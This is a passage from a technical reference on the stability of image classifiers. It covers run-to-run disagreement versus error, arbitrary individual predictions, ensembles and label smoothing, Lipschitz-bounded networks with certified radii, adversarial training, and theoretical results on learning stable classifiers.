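q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).

To find the error rate, split the same inputs by their true class. A share q belong to A, and a run gets these wrong with probability 1 − q. The remaining 1 − q belong to B, and a run gets these wrong with probability q. The error rate is therefore

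q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q),

which equals the disagreement. Since this holds for every value of q, it also holds on average over all inputs.

In the following example, both rates are 5.1%.

| Share of inputs | Share of runs that vote for the leading class | Disagreement | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.0 | 0% | 0% |
| 15% | 0.9 | 18% | 18% |
| 5% | 0.6 | 48% | 48% |

The disagreement rate equals the error rate for each group of inputs, but not for each input. If 90% of runs vote for A on a particular image, two runs disagree on it 18% of the time. The error rate on that image is 10% if it belongs to A and 90% if it belongs to B. The error rate for a group of such images is 18% because 90% of them belong to A and 10% belong to B.

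Jiang and colleagues extend the proof to many classes, using a weaker form of calibration that only has to hold for the classes taken together. If calibration is imperfect, the gap between disagreement and error cannot exceed their measure of calibration error. For runs that differed only in their starting weights, this limit was about 9.8 percentage points and the actual gap was 3.0.

Under calibration, the average votes determine the expected churn exactly, regardless of how confident the individual networks are. This links an average prediction to the boundary's variation more closely than the earlier bound, which used the average probability of one class to limit the share of dissenting runs.

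### When the equality fails

The equality between disagreement and error fails most clearly when runs make the same mistakes. Jordan reports that a regularised linear model trained repeatedly on CIFAR-10 varies in accuracy by less than 0.01 points, because its loss has a single optimum that every run approaches. These runs hardly disagree, no matter how many images they get wrong, so their votes are not calibrated.

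An adversarial perturbation that transfers between networks would also cause errors without disagreement. If it makes every run classify a photograph of a dog as "cat", the runs all agree on that image and are all wrong. Low churn on ordinary or altered images is therefore not evidence that the boundary is far from them.

Disagreement can also differ from error when the test data come from a different source than the training data. Jiang and colleagues used a collection that shows the same seven classes as photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. For pre-trained networks, disagreement matched error for many combinations of training and test styles. It did not match when networks trained on photographs classified cartoons or sketches, or when networks trained on sketches classified photographs.

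Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that calibration can get worse as disagreement increases, which is when an estimate of the error would be most useful. Checking calibration on new data also requires labels, and the method is attractive because it needs none. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the check requires labels, but they don't explain why training produces calibrated votes.

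They also don't explain why, in practice, a single pair of runs comes close to the predicted value. The theorem concerns an average over many runs, and the votes of only two runs are badly calibrated.

### Steady accuracy and arbitrary decisions

Jordan argues that most run-to-run variation in accuracy does little harm, because it comes from the limited size of the test set. He split the CIFAR-10 test images in half and compared 60,000 runs on both halves. The best quarter of runs on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second half.

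For two classes, he derives the size of this variation from calibration. On an image with vote share q, whether a run is right behaves like a biased coin with variance q(1 − q), which is half of 2q(1 − q). The average variance per image is therefore half the error rate. If mistakes on different images are independent, the test accuracy over n images has a variance of about

error rate / (2n).

With a 5% error rate and 10,000 images, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.16 percentage points. Jordan tested the formula on 511 two-class tasks, one for each way of splitting the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups. It predicted the variation almost perfectly (R² = 0.996).

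Mistakes on different test examples were close to independent. If they were fully independent, test accuracy in the ten-class task would have a standard deviation of 0.145 points between runs after 64 passes, and Jordan measured 0.149. From the small excess, he estimated that accuracy on the underlying distribution, rather than on this test set, varied between runs by only 0.033 points.

The conclusion has limits, as the earlier contrast between BERT-Large and BERT-Base suggested. Across 1,000 fine-tuning runs of each network, the same estimate was 2.08 points for BERT-Large and 0.21 for BERT-Base. Among 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, it was 0.034 points for ordinary test photographs but 0.257 for sketches of the same classes. Runs that are equally good on familiar data can therefore differ in quality on unfamiliar data.

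In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) examined predictions for individuals instead of averages. One of their data sets was COMPAS, which contains records of defendants and whether they reoffended. They trained 101 random forests, each on a different random resample of the training data, and compared their predictions for the same people. A random forest combines many decision trees. They repeated this for ten divisions of the data into training and test sets.

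Their measure, self-consistency, is the probability that two of the models agree about a person. If B₀ models predict one outcome and B₁ the other, out of B in total, it is

1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1)).

Self-consistency is 1 when all the models agree and about 0.5 when they split evenly. About half of the people in the COMPAS test sets had a self-consistency below 0.7, so more than about 18% of the models gave the minority prediction for them. For nearly a quarter, it was effectively 0.5, so the prediction depended almost entirely on which model was used. On another standard data set, Old Adult, most people had a self-consistency above 0.9, but predictions were more arbitrary for men than for women.

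These figures come from random forests, so they don't measure how much neural networks vary between seeds. Each resample also leaves out about 37% of the training examples, a much larger change than a new seed. In addition, COMPAS is a hard prediction task, and under calibration a high error rate implies high disagreement.

However, Jordan's data contain similar cases. The networks classified one CIFAR-10 test image correctly in 36.2% of 60,000 runs and a second image in 60.7%, although overall accuracy hardly varied between runs.

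The two findings are therefore compatible, and the dispute is about what counts as harm. Calibration also supports Jordan's side. Where the runs split evenly between two classes, the true labels do too, so no run's answer is more reliable than another's and choosing a different run would not improve accuracy. Cooper and colleagues argue instead that when the runs split this way, the training process is too uncertain to justify either decision about the person. For decisions about individuals, this is the stronger position, because steady average accuracy does not justify deciding someone's case at random.

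### Averages, old networks and sets of answers

Several methods reduce churn without limiting how steeply a single network's score can change. The most direct is to train many networks and return the majority answer. The table shows how often two of these votes, each using newly trained networks, would disagree about one input in a two-class problem.

| Share of runs that vote for class A | Single runs | Votes of 11 runs | Votes of 101 runs |
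|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 18% | 0.06% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 42% | 14% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.55 | 50% | 46% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Voting works well when a clear majority of runs agree, but it does nothing when they split evenly, so the people whose predictions are most arbitrary benefit least. Cooper and colleagues therefore let their ensemble abstain when self-consistency is low. They report that this improves both overall self-consistency and accuracy, but someone then has to decide the cases on which the ensemble abstains in another way.

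Averaging predictions also shows how many mistakes differ between runs. Jordan trained CIFAR-10 networks without random image alterations, and they averaged 87.5% accuracy. A large ensemble of them reached 91.2%, so combining the runs removed about 30% of the errors. A second recipe kept the alterations but used only a fifth of the training images. Its networks were about as accurate on average but varied much less between runs, and their ensemble reached only 89.8%. These results support the claim in View 4 that averaging cancels errors that differ between runs, but most errors remained in both cases.

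Kwok and colleagues also found that averaging helps more when networks vary more. The further an original ResNet and its perturbed copy had diverged, the more accurate their ensemble was. The pattern did not appear in vision transformers fine-tuned on CIFAR-100.

Distillation can reduce churn without the need to run many networks. A designer trains the new network to match an existing network's probabilities as well as the labels, as in *Churn Reduction via Distillation* (2021), which Jiang and colleagues cite. This suits a system that receives regular updates, because users see fewer changed answers. But it ties the new boundary to the old one, including its mistakes, and the first network's answers still depend on its seed.

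Locally adaptive label smoothing, which Bahri and Heinrich Jiang proposed in 2021, instead mixes each training example's label with those of nearby examples. Suppose an image is labelled "cat", and of its ten nearest neighbours, six are labelled "cat" and four "dog". If the original label and the neighbours' average have equal weight, the target is 0.8 for "cat" and 0.2 for "dog". Training then no longer pushes the score towards certainty where neighbouring labels conflict. The method encourages similar probabilities at nearby inputs, so it is closer to a smoothness constraint than voting is, though it doesn't cap the slope of the score.

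An ordinary classifier returns the class with the highest score, so an arbitrarily small change near a tie can replace one answer with another. A classifier can instead return more than one class, as with the inflated argmax of Soloff, Barber and Willett (2024), which returns every class that is close enough to having the highest score.

A two-class classifier can return both classes, A and B, when its probability for A is between 0.45 and 0.55. Any two runs whose probabilities differ by less than 0.1 then have at least one class in common, because returning only A requires a probability of at least 0.55 and returning only B requires at most 0.45. With two classes, returning both has the same practical effect as abstaining, but with ten classes an answer such as "cat or dog" still rules out the other eight.

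The method doesn't help if the probabilities change sharply between runs. If one run gives "cat" a probability of 0.99 and the next gives it 0.01, the two sets have nothing in common. Soloff and colleagues therefore first average the scores of models trained on many resamples of the data, which keeps the effect of any one training example small. Their guarantee holds for any base classifier and any data distribution, but it covers the removal of a single training example, not a new random seed. It limits how often the sets from before and after the removal fail to overlap, averaged over which example is removed.

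## What explicit smoothness constraints change

Without a limit on the slope of the score, training can lower the loss by increasing scores while leaving the decision boundary in place. A limit does not by itself move the boundary, but it caps each input's score at the limit times the input's distance from the boundary, so higher confidence may require a boundary farther from the input. How far the boundary moves depends on the loss, and increasing stability beyond a certain point reduces accuracy.

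### Building the bound layer by layer

A network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants, so designers can limit each layer separately. For a linear layer, the constant is the spectral norm, the greatest factor by which the weight matrix can stretch a vector. ReLU has a constant of 1. If no layer has a constant above 1, neither does the network.

The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants can be far above the network's true constant. Suppose one layer keeps the first of two numbers and multiplies the second by 0.1, and the next layer multiplies the first by 0.1 and keeps the second. Each layer has a constant of 1, but together they shrink both numbers tenfold, so a radius based on the product is ten times too small. Designers therefore prefer orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length.

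Brau and colleagues describe three ways to get such matrices. The first adds a penalty to the loss for departures from orthogonality, which makes the matrices only approximately orthogonal. Small errors compound across layers, so if each of 50 layers has a spectral norm of 1.05, the product of the norms is 11.5. The second computes each matrix from free parameters with a formula that guarantees a spectral norm of at most 1. The bound then holds exactly, but the formula adds computation to every training step. The third starts with orthogonal matrices and changes the optimiser so that every weight update keeps them orthogonal.

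In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) use the third method. Each adjustment is small, so they can approximate the exact update with a few matrix multiplications, and they correct the accumulated error after every pass through the data. They also prove that a single-channel convolution that wraps around at the image edges preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image and may reverse its sign. Their network therefore has no ordinary convolutions and combines neighbouring positions by shifting some of its channels.

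The Lipschitz constant of a transformer is harder to bound because of its self-attention layers. Replacements for these layers with a finite Lipschitz constant exist, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### From score margins to certified radii

Once the Lipschitz bound L is known, a single run of the network gives a certified radius, the distance within which its prediction cannot change. This radius is the score margin divided by √2 × L. Brau and colleagues illustrate this with one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary 56-layer ResNet has a score margin of 10.2 on that image, but the margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A Lipschitz-bounded network has a certified radius of 0.24, which at L = 1 means a score margin of only 0.34. Counting just the top two classes, the ordinary network's confidence is 0.99996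 and the bounded network's is 0.58. Yet the bounded network's certified radius is more than three times the distance at which the ordinary network's prediction changes.

A known Lipschitz bound does not guarantee useful certified radii. Brau and colleagues warn that a 1-Lipschitz network trained without regard to margins may certify radii that are correct but close to zero.

The loss therefore has to reward larger margins. To certify a radius ε, the score margin must exceed √2 × L × ε, which is 0.2 for L = 1 and ε = 0.141. A hinge loss penalises every training input whose margin is below this target. Another loss subtracts the target from the correct class's score before applying cross-entropy. A third method, GloRo, adds an artificial class whose score is the runner-up's score plus the target. This class has the highest score whenever the prediction can't be certified at radius ε, so training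 the network to choose the correct class also trains it to make certifiable predictions.

The guarantee also depends on the software being correct. Brau and colleagues cite work by Tobler and colleagues, who found exploitable errors in GloRo's reference implementation. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance for most of them. The power method is one general source of error. It estimates the spectral norm from below, so stopping it early makes L too small and the certified radius too large.

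### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network both classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius. Hu and colleagues report the following results for their networks on CIFAR-10. The distances are Euclidean, and the last two networks also trained on generated images.

| Parameters | Synthetic images | Accuracy | Certified at 0.141 | Certified at 0.282 | Certified at 0.424 |
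|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| 256 million | Yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Without synthetic images, the larger network was more accurate but had lower certified accuracy at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on a small data set. Synthetic images raised certified accuracy at every radius, and the largest network then did best throughout. Brau and colleagues cite an estimate by Prach and Lampert that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5 percentage points of certified accuracy.

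On ImageNet, a network with 2 billion parameters reached an accuracy of 57.0% and a certified accuracy of 41.2% at a radius of 0.141. Another network of the same size, trained for a radius of 1, reached an accuracy of 41.0% and a certified accuracy of 22.4% at that radius. On 400 of the ImageNet classes, certified accuracy at a radius of 1 rose from 22.9% to 30.0% as the width increased from 1,024 to 4,096. Larger networks can therefore use extra capacity to increase certified distance if the loss rewards it and the data set is large enough.

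These results don't yet surpass randomised smoothing on ImageNet. The 2019 smoothed classifier by Cohen and colleagues had a certified accuracy of 49% even at a radius of 0.5. But the Lipschitz-bounded network needs one run per image instead of 100,000, and its guarantee is not subject to random error.

### A slope limit leaves the boundary's shape free

Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) show in *Pay attention to your loss* that 1-Lipschitz classifiers can have the same boundaries as ordinary networks, although many researchers have assumed they can have only simple ones. Any ordinary network has a finite Lipschitz constant, and dividing its scores by that constant gives a 1-Lipschitz score with exactly the same boundary. The signed distance to a boundary is also 1-Lipschitz, however complicated the boundary is.

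A 1-Lipschitz network, whose slope can't exceed 1, can still learn an intricate boundary. One closely reproduced the signed distance to the fourth stage of the Koch snowflake, a nearly fractal curve with ever smaller triangles along its edges. Another fitted 99.96% of random labels on CIFAR-100, so a slope limit doesn't prevent memorisation either.

For the circle classifier with 100 boundary points, dividing the score by 6,283 reduces its steepest slope to 1. This lowers the co-stability from 0.98 to 0.00016 but leaves the class stability at 0.0025. The signed distance is the largest 1-Lipschitz score with this boundary, but it never exceeds 0.005, so it gives a confidence of at most 0.501.

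Limiting the Lipschitz constant to 1 makes co-stability itself a lower bound on class stability.

### When the loss and its temperature move the boundary

Suppose two training inputs, 1 and −1, have opposite labels, and the score is a linear function of the input that equals zero at a boundary point, which training can move. The table gives the average cross-entropy for two slopes.

| Boundary point | Average loss, slope 1 | Average loss, slope 100 |
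|---|---|---|
| 0 (midway) | 0.313 | Practically 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.392 | 0.00002 |

With a slope of 100, the loss is almost the same whether the boundary is midway between the inputs or right next to one of them. With a slope of 1, moving the boundary from beside one input to the middle lowers the loss by 0.08. Once a network reaches its slope limit, it can no longer lower the loss by scaling up its scores, so it has to move the boundary to lower the loss further.

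The loss can undo this effect. Béthune and colleagues multiply the score by a fixed number τ before computing cross-entropy, so a slope limit of 1 with τ = 100 is equivalent to a slope limit of 100. They call τ a temperature. Unlike the temperature used for calibration, it multiplies the score and applies during training, so changing it can move the boundary.

Under a 1-Lipschitz constraint, raising τ doesn't always change the decision boundary. Suppose the true labels on the circle alternate every 0.01, as the classifier's predictions do. Each input can be paired with its mirror image across the nearest boundary point, which has the opposite label. The scores of the two inputs can differ by no more than the distance between them, so for any τ, no 1-Lipschitz score achieves a lower loss on the pair than the signed distance to the boundary. Raising τ from 1 to 10,000 therefore raises the mean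 confidence over inputs from 0.5006 to 0.986 but leaves all 100 boundary points where they are.

The result changes if one class is rare. Suppose a single arc of length 0.1 belongs to the second class and the rest of the circle to the first. The table shows the best 1-Lipschitz score for three values of τ.

| τ | Length assigned to the second class | Accuracy | Class stability |
|---|---|---|---|
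| 10 | 0 | 90% | No boundary |
| 20 | 0.054 | 95.4% | 0.224 |
| 100 | 0.0999 | 99.99% | 0.205 |

When τ is small, the scores can't differ enough across the circle to make fitting the short arc worthwhile. When τ is below about 13.8, every input gets the majority class. Ignoring the arc helps if its labels are wrong but hurts if they mark a real, rare class. Béthune and colleagues show the same behaviour with mixtures of Gaussian clusters, where the classifier ignores small clusters as noise when τ is low.

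They argue that the usual loss setting, τ = 1, is partly responsible for the poor accuracy of earlier 1-Lipschitz networks. With a better value, a small convolutional network reached 88.2% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 without several standard training aids, such as dropout.

At the other extreme, when the classes are equally common and τ approaches zero, training maximises the average certificate, with certificates for wrong predictions counted as negative. Béthune and colleagues prove that the resulting classifier can be almost as inaccurate as guessing, even if the classes do not overlap. A large average certificate can therefore come from a few inputs with large certificates while many others are misclassified.

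### Adversarial training

Adversarial training changes the loss without limiting the slope everywhere. For each training input x with label y, it searches for the perturbation δ, no longer than a chosen radius ε, that makes the loss largest. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss at x + δ and repeats the search with the new weights. In symbols, it tries to minimise the average of

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y).

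In the example with two inputs, let ε be 0.5 and the slope 100. If the boundary is at 0.9, the search can move the input at 1 to 0.5, where its score has the wrong sign and a magnitude of 40. The average loss is then about 20, compared with almost zero for a boundary midway between the inputs. Larger scores increase this loss further. The loss penalises any boundary within ε of a training input, but moving the boundary much farther away than ε reduces the loss very little.

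Adversarial training searches only approximately for the worst perturbation, so it may miss it and underestimate the worst-case loss. It therefore gives no certificate of robustness. Brau and colleagues note that many defences without guarantees looked successful until researchers tried stronger or better-tuned attacks.

### Measured distance and curvature

Paiton and colleagues compared the ordinary CIFAR-10 network from the beginning of this reference with a network of the same architecture adversarially trained with a radius of 0.5. They used 100 test images, ten from each class, and both networks classified all of them correctly.

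The accuracy they report at each distance is the network's test accuracy multiplied by the share of the 100 images that keep their class, so dividing it by the test accuracy shows how many images keep their class.

| Distance moved in the worst direction found | Images keeping their class, ordinary training | Images keeping their class, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54 | 95 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 88 |
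| 0.5 | 0 | 72 |
| 1 | 0 | 40 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 |

The median distance to the boundary was between 0.1 and 0.25 for the ordinary network and between 0.5 and 1 for the adversarially trained one. These counts also bound the mean distance, which was between 0.06 and 0.19 after ordinary training and at least 0.63 after adversarial training, so it grew at least threefold. The true distances may be shorter, because any attack can miss closer boundary points. If the adversarially trained network were harder for the attack to search, the comparison would overstate the improvement.

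Moving away from the worst direction made a larger difference for the adversarially trained network. Along the tenth perpendicular direction, 81 of its 100 images kept their class at a distance of 1.

For 50 of the images, Paiton and colleagues also measured the boundary's curvature at the points they had found along the first ten directions. In a space of 3,072 dimensions, the boundary has 3,071 principal curvatures at each point, one for each of a set of perpendicular directions along the surface. All of them are zero if the boundary is flat. The boundary was flatter after adversarial training, especially close to the images. The difference was large in the directions that attacks use and smaller in random ones.

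The researchers repeated the measurements with a much larger network, a WideResNet-70-16. Its boundary distances were nearly the same as the smaller network's with ordinary training and somewhat larger with adversarial training. Both differences were much smaller than the difference between ordinary and adversarial training. Boundary distance also depended more on the training method than on test accuracy. For a given architecture, the training images were the same apart from the perturbations, so the choice of images can't explain why the boundary moved.

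The CIFAR-10 experiments included only one trained network for each combination of architecture and method, so the evidence that seeds matter little comes from MNIST alone.

### Weaker measures

Weight decay, label smoothing, gradient penalties and mixup are milder than a strict slope limit. All of them tend to lower confidence, but lower confidence does not reliably show whether the boundary has moved. The effects in the table follow from the form of each loss, and their size in a trained image classifier would have to be measured.

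| Measure | Confidence | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | Limits it by limiting the weights | No direct effect, and can favour a closer boundary |
| Label smoothing | Sets a target below 1 | No direct effect |
| Gradient penalty | Lowers it by discouraging steep scores | Can increase it, but may miss small steep regions |
| Mixup | Lowers it between training inputs | Can increase it along lines between those inputs |

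Weight decay penalises the sum of squared weights, so in the earlier pair of 100-dimensional networks it would favour the fragile one, although both were equally confident on the training inputs.

Label smoothing replaces the targets of 1 and 0 with less extreme values, such as 0.95 and 0.05. With two classes, the loss is then lowest at a score gap of ln 19, or about 2.94. A wider gap raises the loss, which stops confidence on the training inputs from approaching 1. But a network can reach that gap a tiny distance from its boundary and keep the gap constant beyond that point. Its loss can be the same as that of a network with a distant boundary.

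A gradient penalty adds the average squared slope of the score at the training inputs to the loss. This average can be low even if steep regions lie close to almost every input. For example, suppose inputs are spread evenly through a ten-dimensional ball of radius 1, and the score is 1 except in 100,000 small dips placed at random. Each dip has a radius of 0.1, and the score falls steadily to −1 at its centre. The slope inside a dip is 20, but the dips together fill only about 0.001% of the ball, so the average squared slope is about 0.004. Nearly every input is still within 0.5 of the centre of a dip, where the predicted class is different.

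Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026) point out in *Geometrically Constrained Learning II* that prediction error is an average over inputs, whereas a Lipschitz limit must hold for every pair of inputs. A function can therefore agree closely with a smooth one on almost all inputs and still be arbitrarily steep in a small region.

Mixup assigns a target of 0.7 for "cat" to a blend of 70% cat image and 30% dog image. The predicted probability should therefore change evenly along the line between two images of different classes, with the boundary halfway. This might reduce the number of regions along such lines, which Li and colleagues counted. The boundary can still be close to an image in other directions.

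### The cost in accuracy

Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered CIFAR-10 test accuracy from 95.25% to 90.83%. On MNIST, accuracy fell only from 98.59% to 98.56%, while the share of correctly classified images that kept their class at a distance of 2 rose from about 2% to 70%.

The accuracy lost under a strict slope limit varies just as much. On CIFAR-10, the best network by Hu and colleagues reached 92.7% accuracy, only 2.6 points below the ordinary network measured by Paiton and colleagues, though the two differ in size and training data. On ImageNet, even the network trained for the smaller radius reached only 57.0%, compared with 77.84% for the ordinary network that Zhang and colleagues trained in 2016.

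Krishnan, Al Makdah and Pasqualetti (2020), in *Lipschitz Bounds and Provably Robust Training by Laplacian Smoothing*, argue that beyond some point a model can't be made smoother without raising its average loss, whatever its architecture. They search over all functions with a given Lipschitz limit instead of only those that a particular network can represent. For a chosen average loss, they find the smallest possible Lipschitz constant, which depends only on the loss function and the data distribution.

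In Béthune and colleagues' argument, rescaling lowers the slope without changing accuracy. This is compatible with the result above because loss and accuracy are different measures. The earlier example of the circle with alternating labels illustrates this if the loss is the squared difference between the score and the label, which is −1 or 1.

| Slope limit | Lowest average loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
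| 1 | 0.995 | 100% |
| 200 | 0.33 | 100% |
| 2,000 | 0.033 | 100% |

The trade-off that Krishnan and colleagues prove applies to the loss column. It limits how decisive a smooth score can be, but it doesn't imply that accuracy must fall or that a lower slope would move the boundary.

Whether accuracy must fall depends on the gap between the true classes. On this circle, there is no gap, and every perfectly accurate classifier has a class stability of 0.0025. If the nearest inputs of different classes are 1 apart, a boundary midway between the classes is perfectly accurate and at least 0.5 from every input. Béthune and colleagues prove that a 1-Lipschitz network can classify perfectly whenever there is such a gap, and they cite evidence that the classes in MNIST and CIFAR-10 are separable. That evidence comes from finite collections of images, so it can't rule out closer pairs among other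 images.

A smoothness constraint with a large enough radius conflicts with the labels. Paiton and colleagues show an image of a ship that needed a change of length 1.12 to fool the adversarially trained network, and the changed image could pass for a car at first glance. An image of a horse changed by 1.2 still clearly showed a horse. Requiring the same radius around every image would therefore be reasonable for some images and wrong for others.

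Part of the accuracy lost under smoothness constraints is due to limited data, since adding synthetic images raised both accuracy and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. More data and computation may not recover all of it. Brau and colleagues cite a study by Bartoldson and colleagues, in which adversarial training with 300 million generated images reached 74% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. The study's scaling law predicts that this accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as the researchers used.

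### Learning stable classifiers efficiently

Even if an accurate and stable classifier exists, finding it might take far more computation than finding an accurate one. Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, study this question for Gaussian inputs with a standard deviation of 1 in each of d coordinates. In their terms, a classifier has boundary profile K if, for every distance r, at most a fraction Kr of inputs lies within r of the boundary. Such a classifier has a class stability of at least 1/(2K). A flat boundary through the centre meets this condition with K = 1.

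An older method fits a polynomial to the labels and uses its sign as the prediction. It can match the accuracy of the best classifier with profile K, but the polynomial's boundary may run close to far more inputs than that classifier's does. Limiting how much the polynomial varies within a distance r of each input would address this directly, but computing that variation exactly is NP-hard in the worst case.

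Lange and colleagues instead give the polynomial an extra input, a, for distance. At a = 0, it approximates the label. At a = r, it should give an upper bound on the values within r of the input, and at a = −r, a lower bound. The training data contain no distances, but the bounds must be consistent, so the polynomial has to change at least as fast with a as it does with the original input. The algorithm penalises violations of this rule and keeps the average gap between the two bounds small. It then smooths the polynomial and predicts a class by comparing its value at a = 0 with a random threshold.

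The resulting classifier's error is at most a chosen ε above that of the best classifier with profile K, and the share of inputs within r of the resulting classifier's boundary is at most a constant times Kr. When Kr is no larger than about ε, the running time is roughly d to the power K²/ε², apart from constants and logarithmic factors in the exponent. This nearly matches a known lower bound for a broad class of algorithms that need not produce a stable classifier, so requiring stability adds little computation in this setting.

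The theorem compares the algorithm only with the best stable classifier, so it doesn't settle whether requiring stability reduces accuracy. A less stable classifier may still fit the data better. The algorithm is also far too slow for practical use. For K = 1, ε = 0.1 and the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, the running-time formula gives about 10³⁴⁹ steps, ignoring constants.

The companion paper by Lange and colleagues gives a similar result for real-valued functions. Its algorithm returns a function that obeys the slope limit everywhere and whose average error is at most ε above that of the best function with the same limit. It first fits a polynomial while bounding the average squared amount by which the slope exceeds the limit. This can leave small steep regions, like the dips that a gradient penalty misses. A correction step then recomputes the value at each input from values at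 random nearby points, and final smoothing and rescaling bring the slope within the limit everywhere. For a fixed slope limit and accuracy, the running time grows polynomially with the number of dimensions, but the proof again requires Gaussian inputs.
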